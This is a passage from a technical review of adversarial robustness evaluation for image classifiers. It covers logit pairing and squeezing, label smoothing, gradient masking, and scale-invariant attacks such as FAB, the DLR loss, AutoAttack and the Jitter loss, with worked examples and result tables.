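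Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a broader test. They trained their own CLP and squeezed networks, since none were public, and attacked 1,000 test pictures from each dataset in three ways:

- **Default:** 40 steps of 2.55 on MNIST, and 10 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, from one random starting point.
- **Long:** 200 steps of 50 on MNIST, and 400 steps of 4 on CIFAR-10, again from one starting point.
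- **Restarts:** the long attack from 10,000 starting points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. A picture counts as lost if any of these runs succeeds.

The CIFAR-10 limit was 16 instead of the usual 8, so the figures on the right are lower than they would be in the standard test. "Half adversarial" means half of each training batch consisted of attacked pictures.

| Training | MNIST default | MNIST long | MNIST restarts | CIFAR-10 default | CIFAR-10 long | CIFAR-10 restarts |
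|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, otherwise clean | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial + ALP | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

Under attack, clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing kept essentially none of their accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) kept most of its accuracy on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10, and it beat training on half adversarial and half clean images by one to three percentage points. But when all the training images were adversarial, adding ALP slightly lowered accuracy under attack on both datasets.

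On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a stronger attack cut the adversarial accuracy of CLP from 12.2% to 0.7% and that of logit squeezing from 12.8% to 0.8%. A released ALP model fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Full adversarial training retained 16.3%, and ALP raised this to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even ALP's small gains are real, since a still stronger attack might remove them.

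Their plots of the loss around individual images suggest why PGD failed. Around the CLP and squeezed networks, the loss has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs the nearest one, which often isn't high enough to change the classification. Restarts help because they let PGD reach different peaks. If one run in a thousand finds an adversarial example, 10,000 independent runs will all miss only about once in 22,000 cases.

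A black-box check would not necessarily have exposed the problem. When Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, a single run left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. An estimated gradient leads to the same local maxima of the loss as an exact one. One run of the random search from *Square Attack* (2019) reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.6%, below the 5.0% that PGD reached with 10,000 restarts. On the squeezed CIFAR-10 network, the random search was weaker than PGD with restarts, leaving 7.2% accuracy compared with 1.7%.

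### The logit gap divided by the gradient gap

The best case for the penalties came from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They asked how large a change an attacker needs if the logits respond to the picture in straight lines. To make class $i$ overtake the correct class $y$, the attacker has to close the gap $z_y - z_i$. Moving every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction closes it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients. The smallest sufficient change is therefore

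$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i \rVert_1}$$

$\epsilon_L$ is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. In the toy picture with logits (4, 2, 1), the logit gap is 2. Lowering the first pixel by 1 closes the logit gap by 0.20 and raising the second by 1 closes it by 0.10, so the gradient gap is 0.30 and $\epsilon_L$ is about 6.7. This agrees with the earlier attack, which failed at a distance of 6 and succeeded at 8.

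Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the logit gap 20 and the gradient gap 3, and dividing them by 10 makes the gaps 0.2 and 0.03. The ratio is still 6.7 in both cases, so a defence that only rescales the logits gains nothing. To raise the ratio, a defence has to widen the logit gap faster than the gradient gap, or shrink the gradient gap faster than the logit gap. It can shrink the gradient gap by making the individual gradients smaller or by making them point the same way, so that the attacker can't lower the correct logit without lowering its rival too.

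Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both gaps, but the gradient gap much more. They hoped that penalising the logits, known as logit squeezing, would have the same effect, but by itself it didn't. Label smoothing, which they also tested, shrank both gaps about equally, and accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 0.00%. When they added random noise to the training images, the gradient gap fell much further. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8, a strongly squeezed network trained with noise reached 52.55% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 92.68% against 87.25%.

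They did try stronger attacks on a similar network. Nine restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%, and 1,000 steps on the margin loss lowered it to 40.94%, which they say is worse than adversarial training. But they varied the restarts and steps separately, and Mosbach and colleagues had needed both. The network's true accuracy under attack could therefore be well below 40.94%.

The ratio is also a poor guide to robustness when gradients are masked, because it uses only the gradient at the original image. A network that is flat there but steep a short distance away has a tiny gradient gap and a large $\epsilon_L$, but may still be easy to fool. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy, close to the 56.22% measured under a one-step attack. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the permitted changes are much larger, it predicted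 56.73%, but the measured accuracy was 95.25%.

Small logits are probably more a symptom of robustness than a cause. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) confirmed that adversarially trained networks have smaller logits and smaller gaps between them. They also transferred much of these networks' robustness to a second network by training it to copy their logits on clean images, but slight changes to the copied values weakened or destroyed the effect. A penalty on overall logit size does not teach a network these detailed values.

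### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with something less certain. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ for the correct class and $\alpha/K$ for each other class. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.9$ these are 0.19 and 0.09. A network that matches them exactly has a logit gap of

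$$\log \frac{0.19}{0.09} \approx 0.75$$

so label smoothing limits the logit gap without an explicit penalty. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that it improved robustness against several standard attacks, at no extra training cost.

Much of this improvement could be masking. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.9$ and no adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 94.74%, and its accuracy under attack was:

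| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 67.17% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps on the margin loss | 74.10% |
| The same, from 20 starting points chosen to vary the logits | 0.15% |
| PGD pictures made on an undefended network | 8.15% |

Several of the warning signs from 2018 were present. The one-step attack beat the 20-step one, and adversarial images made on another network beat both. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, which had been enough to break defensive distillation, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Changing the attack's starting points lowered it to almost zero.

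Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, later isolated the effect in a case study. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step adversarial examples with large random starts and varied only the label smoothing. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. They then built an attack that uses a second, unmasked network to guide the search. On a larger network of the same kind, accuracy was 74.5% under PGD and 29.7% under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 41.2% and 1.6%. Feature Scatter, which had shown only faint warning signs in Gomes's tests, also uses label smoothing, and the guided attack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.5% to 40.9%.

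The masking largely disappeared when Naseer and colleagues combined label smoothing with ten-step adversarial training. Whether it occurs seems to depend on how the rest of the training is done, but nobody has fully explained why, and Fu and colleagues say they did not find the cause. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothed labels always weaken the training gradient, which leaves the loss flat near the training images, but smoothing can also strengthen the gradient. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that logit is −0.01 with an ordinary label and +0.09 with a target of 0.9, which is nine times as large in magnitude.

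Researchers now use smoothed labels mostly as an aid within adversarial training, a practice that *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes. Even in that role, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds basic label smoothing inadequate for hard training images, and proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

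### Zero loss in ordinary networks

Large logits remained a problem too, including in networks that nobody had designed as a defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with nothing to restrain its weights, attacked it with FGSM at a limit of 8, and compared the pictures on which the attack succeeded and failed:

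| Average | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Gradient size | 2.07 | 0.03 |
| Logit gap | 7.20 | 18.73 |

A gap of 18.73 is about where single precision rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, and many of the failed pictures had a loss below $10^{-8}$. (The average loss is higher because a minority had much smaller gaps.)

Two changes to the one-step attack show that the attack was at fault. The comparison alone couldn't prove this, because pictures with large logit gaps might really be harder to attack. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the loss reduced the network's accuracy from 14.04% to 3.51%. Aiming at the second most likely class instead, which gives a large loss and a usable gradient, reduced it to 3.08%. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.24% without either change, so in this case the zero loss mainly hurt the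 one-step attack.

PGD was less reliable on wider networks, which could lead to false conclusions about network design. When Lee and Chandrakasan limited the L2 (Euclidean) size of the perturbation, a network 16 times as wide as another looked 10.14 points more robust under PGD. After they corrected for zero loss and for non-differentiable points in the network, the difference fell to 0.41 points. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the zero-loss problem but didn't remove it.

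Cross-entropy attacks can therefore fail on both inflated and squeezed logits, but the remedies differ. Rescaling worked for Lee and Chandrakasan's network because its adversarial examples were easy to find once the gradient was usable. It probably would not have helped with Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network, because the logit gaps there were already below 1. The margin loss also failed on that network, and the attack needed better starting points.

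## The first scale-invariant attacks and the re-test of published defences, 2019 to 2020

Dividing the logits by a constant repairs a cross-entropy attack only if the attacker guesses a suitable constant. In 2019 and 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed two attacks whose steps stay the same when the logits are multiplied by any positive number, and re-tested dozens of published defences. Robust accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40% for one model with very large logits, and from about 89% to zero for another. Logit scale explains most of both drops, but not why their new loss did better on average than the margin loss, which a constant multiplier hardly affects.

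### Stepping to the nearest boundary

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced an attack known as FAB. PGD looks for any adversarial example within a fixed limit, whereas FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. It treats each logit as a straight-line function of the picture near the current point, and estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class $i$. If the size of a change means the largest change to any colour value, that distance, $d_i$, is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, the ratio that Shafahi and colleagues had used to estimate robustness. One iteration then goes as follows:

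1. Choose the wrong class with the smallest $d_i$.
2. Find the point on its estimated boundary closest to the current picture, and the point closest to the original picture.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, with a small overshoot to get across the boundary. The second point keeps the search near the original.
4. If the classifier gets the new picture wrong, record it, go a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continue from there.

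For the toy picture with logits (4, 2, 1), $d_i$ is about 6.7 for the second class and 3/0.15 = 20 for the third, so FAB moves towards the boundary with the second class. The nearest point on that boundary is the picture (93.3, 156.7), where the logits are (3, 3, 1).

Multiplying all logits by $c$ doesn't change these distances. The estimated boundary is the set of pictures $x'$ for which

$$(z_i - z_y) + (\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y) \cdot (x' - x) = 0$$

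and multiplying the left side by $c$ leaves that set unchanged. The remaining steps depend only on these distances and boundaries and on which class has the largest logit. FAB therefore returns the same picture at every scale. Adding a number to all the logits has no effect either, because the formulas contain only differences.

### The difference of logits ratio

In the work that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein built the same invariance into a loss that PGD can use. Write the logits in decreasing order as $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ and so on. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, is

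$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator, with the minus sign, is the margin loss. The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the classification is correct, and positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

If we add a number $b$ to every logit, it cancels in both differences. If we multiply every logit by a positive number $c$, their order stays the same, and the fraction gains a factor of $c$ on the top and on the bottom, which also cancels. For the logits (4, 2, 1) the loss is −2/3 at every scale:

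| Multiplier | Logits | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | 0.170 | −2 | −0.667 |
| 10 | (40, 20, 10) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.667 |
| 100 | (400, 200, 100) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.667 |

Standard single-precision software returns a cross-entropy loss of exactly 0 for the last two rows. For the last row, the whole gradient is also zero because the logit gap of 200 exceeds the underflow limit of 103.

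A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator includes the fourth logit to keep the loss from becoming constant. If the denominator were $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, the loss would equal −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and the target class had the third largest, and its gradient would be zero. With the fourth logit included, the logits (4, 2, 1, 0), with the first class correct and the third as the target, give a loss of −3/3.5 = −0.857, which can change as the attack proceeds.

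The ordinary DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four. Neither is defined for a two-class classifier, where an attacker can use the margin loss instead.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss. These rules only compare loss values, so multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't affect them.

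AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, FAB, and the random-search attack Square. The first version used the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB, and the final version uses the targeted forms. The settings are the same for every model, so a defence's developers can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

The first comparison covered 33 models without random components, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Many of the published figures were too high for reasons other than large logits, as three CIFAR-10 defences illustrate.

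### A saturated model that was fairly robust

In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) trained networks by sampling points on their decision boundaries and controlling where those boundaries lie. The resulting CIFAR-10 model has logit gaps in the thousands, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%.

Croce and Hein tested whether the scale of the logits caused the failure by dividing them by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy each time. They used 1,000 test images and a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 7.9 on the 0 to 255 scale), and recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. Without rescaling, nearly every entry was zero and the attack hardly worked. Rescaling restored the gradient, and the same attack then gave a much better estimate of robust accuracy,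 which is direct evidence that rounding had caused the failure.

Adjusting the steps did not help. In a separate comparison with five restarts, Croce and Hein tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), as well as Auto-PGD. All seven attacks on cross-entropy left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, which suggests that there was no gradient to follow for almost every picture.

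AutoAttack reduced the model's robust accuracy sharply, to 40.22%, but this was still about half of its clean accuracy. The standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of only 44.04% under AutoAttack at almost the same perturbation limit. The model was therefore fairly robust, even though the usual test gave no useful measure of its robustness. A saturated loss is evidence that the measurement is unreliable, but it is little evidence of whether the model is robust.

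Atzmon and colleagues had also published a figure well below 79.67%. They reported 43.17%, which was only about three points too high. Their MNIST figure was 6.5 points too high, at 97.35% against 90.85% under AutoAttack.

### Two defences with almost nothing left

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network without softmax. They fixed a centre for each class in advance and penalised the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of the correct class. At test time the network picks the class with the nearest centre and uses softmax only to produce probabilities. The version without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced this to 89.48%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.00%.

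Large logit gaps are a plausible explanation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that this defence's largest logit tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200. A gap of 200 makes all the cross-entropy weights underflow in single precision.

In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein tested this by dividing the logits by a million:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
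| PGD, original logits | one tenth of the limit | 90.2% |
| PGD, original logits | half the limit | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | one tenth of the limit | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | half the limit | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none needed | 0.3% |

Rescaling alone removed 77 to 88 percentage points of apparent robustness. The 12.9% left at the smaller step size may be partly due to the choice of divisor. Dividing a logit gap of 200 by a million gives 0.0002, so the attack weights all nine wrong classes almost equally.

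*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports a much smaller effect. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, and getting below 0.5% took an attack aimed directly at the class centres. The two tests must have differed in more than the divisor, because without rescaling one started from 24% and the other from 90.2%. The paper leaves as an exercise whether PGD on the margin loss could bring accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein ran that attack, and accuracy fell to between 0.4% and 1.9% with fixed steps and under 0.2% with Auto-PGD. The margin loss differs from cross-entropy mainly in having no softmax to saturate, so logit scale very probably explains most of the apparent robustness in this case.

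Here too the inventors had noticed part of the problem, and warned that cross-entropy was a poor choice for the attack. Their published figure of 31.4% came from attacking their own training loss. Their adversarially trained version is a better example of a saturated loss distorting a published result. They reported 55.0% robust accuracy for it, close to the 55.91% measured with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but the margin loss lowered this to about 44% and AutoAttack to 43.48%.

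The third defence had a different weakness. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to keep the outputs for different classes far apart, so that the outputs an attacker could reach from one class would not overlap with those of another. The paper reported 32.32% robust accuracy, but Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced this to 8.16%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%.

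Cross-entropy was good enough to break the defence when the attack took larger steps. With five restarts, PGD on cross-entropy left 17.04% accuracy when each step was a tenth of the perturbation limit, and 4.39% when each step was twice the limit. The margin loss gave nearly the same figures, 18.27% and 4.42%. If saturation had been the main obstacle, changing the loss should have helped far more than changing the step size.

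### Averages and worst failures

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with each of the three losses on 43 models, under a limit on the largest change to any colour value. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

The models of Atzmon and Pang account for nearly two thirds of the average gain from switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss. On most of the other models, the choice between these two losses changed the result by a point or two, sometimes in favour of cross-entropy.

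For someone testing a new defence, the worst failure may matter more than the average. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best of the four on the same model. In the first version of AutoAttack, with five restarts for each gradient-based attack, the largest shortfalls were:

| Attack | Largest shortfall | Model on which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 85 points | Class centres, without adversarial training |
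| Square | 70 points | Training that shapes the network's input gradients |
| FAB | 59 points | A deliberately discontinuous network |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | under 11 points | The same discontinuous network |

The DLR loss was by far the most reliable of the four. FAB is also scale-invariant but had a shortfall of 59 points, so scale invariance doesn't protect an attack from other kinds of gradient masking.

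### Why the DLR loss beats the margin loss on some models

Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss is not scale-invariant, so a defender could in principle use extreme rescaling against it. But an ordinary constant multiplier doesn't change the signs of the loss's gradient, so PGD takes the same steps. Rescaling would affect the attack only if the multiplier were large or small enough to push the logits or their gradients outside the range of the number format.

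Suppose we computed the DLR loss but treated its denominator as a constant when taking the gradient. The loss would still have the same value at every scale, but its gradient would be the margin loss's gradient divided by a positive number. PGD would then behave exactly as it does with the margin loss, so the DLR loss's advantage over the margin loss must come from the way its denominator changes with the image. This is an inference from the formula, though Croce and Hein mention that the denominator favours images whose two largest logits are close together and well above the third.

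The gradient shows what the denominator does. For a correctly classified picture, let

$$r = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating the DLR loss gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} \Big[ \nabla_x z_{(2)} - (1 - r)\, \nabla_x z_{(1)} - r\, \nabla_x z_{(3)} \Big]$$

The margin loss gives a weight of 1 each to raising the runner-up logit and lowering the correct one. The DLR loss also gives a weight of 1 to raising the runner-up, but it splits the other weight, with $1 - r$ on lowering the correct logit and $r$ on lowering the third-largest. For the logits (4, 2, 1), $r$ is 2/3, so the attack puts twice as much weight on lowering the third logit as on lowering the correct one. If the two largest wrong logits are almost equal, as in (4, 2, 1.9), $r$ is about 0.95, which leaves a weight of only about 0.05 on lowering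 the correct logit.

On some models, an attack works better if it ignores the correct class's logit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied defences in which the two terms of the margin loss push many pixels in opposite directions, and the correct-class term dominates even though following it doesn't help the attack. On four such defences, PGD that only raised the runner-up's logit was more effective than PGD on the full margin loss. On a network with standard adversarial training it was less effective, as expected.

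Croce and Hein's results fit this explanation well. The table gives robust accuracy in whole percentages for the three losses, using Auto-PGD with five restarts. The first five rows are the CIFAR-10 models on which the DLR loss clearly outperformed the margin loss.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 62 | 52 | 49 | 37 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69 | 64 | 49 | 36 |
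| Sensible adversarial training | 55 | 53 | 48 | 34 |
| Bilateral training, first model | 57 | 55 | 41 | 29 |
| Bilateral training, second model | 68 | 64 | 37 | 27 |
| Atzmon's model | 79 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Class centres, no adversarial training | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45 | 46 | 46 | 44 |

The five models come from the four defences on which Ma and colleagues found that raising the runner-up alone worked better. On these five models, the DLR loss gained about 63 points in total over the margin loss. Across all 43 models it gained only about 40 points in total, so it was slightly worse on balance on the other 38. On the two models where logit scale had severely weakened cross-entropy attacks, the margin loss did as well as the DLR loss or better. On Atzmon's model, the margin loss reduced robust accuracy to just under the 40.22% reached by the full AutoAttack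 set.

Label smoothing probably contributes a lot to this. Feature Scatter, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all use it, and it pushes the wrong-class logits towards equality, which makes $r$ large. Ma and colleagues argue that it also shrinks the wrong classes' gradients, so that the correct-class term dominates. They tested this by adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. But under an attack that first targets one term of the margin loss and then both, accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it. This explains at least part of the masking previously seen in label-smoothed networks.

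Ma and colleagues also found imbalanced gradients in a defence called max-margin adversarial training, but Croce and Hein's figures for the two losses on that defence are about equal. The step size also matters. On the first bilateral model, fixed steps of a tenth of the perturbation limit left accuracy at 59.93% with the margin loss and 61.40% with the DLR loss. Steps of twice the limit left it at 52.56% and 38.23%. The change of direction seems to help on that model only if the attack also takes large steps.

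### Where the DLR loss falls short

The denominator of the DLR loss can also make an attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. On the toy picture with logits (40, 20, 10), the attacker should lower the third pixel, because raising it by 1 adds 1.0 to the correct logit and only 0.5 to the second. But raising it also increases the DLR loss from −20/30 = −0.667 to −20.5/31 = −0.661, so PGD on that loss raises the pixel. A similar effect may explain why Atzmon's model kept 45% accuracy under the DLR loss and only 40% under the margin loss.

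Targeting each wrong class in turn makes the attack much stronger. Ma and colleagues measured 52.87% robust accuracy for the adversarial interpolation defence with the ordinary DLR loss and 37.53% with the targeted version. They also replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own. Across 17 defences, the results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.40 percentage points, so the final version of AutoAttack already handled most of the gradient imbalance.

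No choice of loss makes a gradient-based attack reliable if the network's gradients are uninformative. The discontinuous network in the table of shortfalls uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest units in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which units win, so the loss is a series of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. Croce and Hein measured an accuracy under attack of 32.38% with cross-entropy and 31.27% with the DLR loss. FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean pictures, so it found no adversarial examples. Square, which needs no gradient, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures when they gave it more queries and restarts.

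*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a more effective attack on the same defence. At each step, the attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which smooths out the plateaus. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, although it used ordinary cross-entropy.

The same work describes a defence in which rounding destroyed the gradient before the attack loss was applied. The defence combined several networks, and its code passed their outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax before the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. Its inventors had reported 57% robust accuracy. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switching to the margin loss reduced this to below 20%, and targeting every wrong class from five starting points reduced it to below 5%. A scale-invariant loss applied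 after the original operations would probably not have helped, because it can't restore a gradient that an earlier operation has destroyed.

AutoAttack still includes cross-entropy, despite its 85-point failure. On many ordinary adversarially trained models, cross-entropy is slightly stronger than the DLR loss. It reduced the robust accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.56%, compared with 46.03% for the DLR loss. Croce and Hein also kept it for randomised models, whose answers to the same input can vary. An attack on such a model has to make a wrong answer likely, not just possible, and cross-entropy directly lowers the probability of the correct class. It beat the DLR loss in all nine tests on randomised models, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

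## Adding noise to the attacker's loss, 2021

AutoAttack gets much of its strength from running a separate attack against each of nine wrong classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to make one attack try several classes with less computation. Their loss, Jitter, rescales the logits and adds fresh random noise to the model's output at every step. The rescaling deals with logits that are too large or too small. The noise changes which wrong classes the attack moves toward, but can't restore a vanished gradient. It removed more than ten points of apparent robustness from one unusual model, but usually less than one point from ordinary robust models.

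The noise exists only in the attacker's calculation, and the model under attack stays the same. (Defenders have also added noise to models' outputs, which is a different idea with different problems.)

### The classes that attacks reach

Schwinn and colleagues first ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss against 19 robust CIFAR-10 models and examined which wrong classes the models predicted. Most errors were confusions within a few pairs of classes, such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. On CIFAR-100, attacks produced only 17% of the possible combinations of true and predicted class. On ImageNet they produced 1.4%, while a perfectly varied attack could have produced 7.2%.

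Of the 10,000 test pictures, 2,423 fooled all 19 models and 3,298 fooled none. Schwinn and colleagues tracked both groups during an attack on one model. Pictures in the first group usually crossed the decision boundary within a step or so, while the margin hardly changed for those in the second. They concluded that the attack explores too little. That is plausible, but a picture with no adversarial example within the limit could behave the same way.

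### The Jitter loss, step by step

For a picture with logits $z$ and correct class $y$, the attacker computes the loss as follows:

1. Divide all the logits by the largest absolute value among them, then multiply by 10.
2. Apply the softmax to get probabilities $s_i$.
3. Add a separate Gaussian random number $n_i$ to each probability. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is between 0 and 0.2.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the result and the correct label $Y$, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
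5. If the model already gets the picture wrong, divide this distance by the size of the change to the picture.

Until the attack succeeds, the loss is therefore

$$L = \lVert s + n - Y \rVert_2, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\left(10\, \frac{z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right)$$

and the attack tries to make it larger. For the logits (4, 2, 1), with the first class correct and one possible draw of the noise:

| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
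|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Divided by 4, times 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Softmax | 0.9928 | 0.0067 | 0.0005 |
| Noise | +0.0500 | −0.0800 | +0.1200 |
| Sum, minus the correct label | 0.0428 | −0.0733 | 0.1205 |

The length of the last row is 0.147, which is the loss. Without noise it would be 0.010.

Schwinn and colleagues write in their conclusion that they add the noise to the logits, but their formula and code add it after the softmax. Later descriptions also differ. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) puts the noise on the softmax output, while *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) puts it on the logits.

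Step 1 makes the loss scale-invariant because multiplying all the logits by a positive number multiplies the divisor by the same number. The rescaled logits lie between −10 and 10, so the logit gap is at most 20, far below the gap of 103 at which single-precision weights underflow.

Unlike the DLR loss, Jitter changes if we add the same number to every logit, even though the model's decisions stay the same. Adding 100 to the logits above gives (104, 102, 101), which rescale to about (10, 9.8, 9.7), and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.39. An attacker could avoid this by subtracting the average logit first.

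Step 5 does not affect how many pictures the attack breaks, because it runs only after a success and the attack keeps the smaller change only if it still fools the model. On average over 30 models, this step reduced the Euclidean size of the change to 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy. The attacks using the other losses in that comparison did not shrink their changes after succeeding.

### What the noise does to the gradient

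The random numbers don't depend on the picture, so they have no gradient of their own. They act by changing how much each class counts. Write $e_i$ for the entries of $s + n - Y$, the last row of the table, and $\hat z_i$ for the rescaled logits. The derivative of the distance with respect to $s_i$ is $e_i / L$, and the derivative of $s_i$ with respect to $\hat z_k$ is $s_i(1 - s_i)$ if $i = k$ and $-s_i s_k$ otherwise. Combining them gives

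$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat z_k} = \frac{s_k\,(e_k - \bar e)}{L}, \qquad \bar e = \sum_j s_j e_j$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the $e_j$, weighted by the probabilities. In the example, the weights on the rescaled logits are:

| Loss | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | −0.0098 | +0.0094 | +0.0004 |
| With the noise above | +0.0049 | −0.0052 | +0.0003 |

With this draw, the attack raises the correct logit and lowers the runner-up's, so the next step widens the gap it should narrow. The third class is the only wrong class whose logit the attack still tries to raise.

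Noise often reverses the sign of the runner-up's weight when the network is confident. In that case $\bar e$ is close to $e_y$, so the weight is positive only if $e_2$ is larger than $e_1$. Without noise, the difference between them is 0.014. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the difference between two noise values has a standard deviation of 0.14, so about 46% of draws reverse the weight. The noise matters much less closer to the boundary. In the toy attack at the start, the logits had reached (3.1, 2.9, 1) after three steps. The difference at that point is 0.69, nearly five standard deviations, so a reversal almost never happens.

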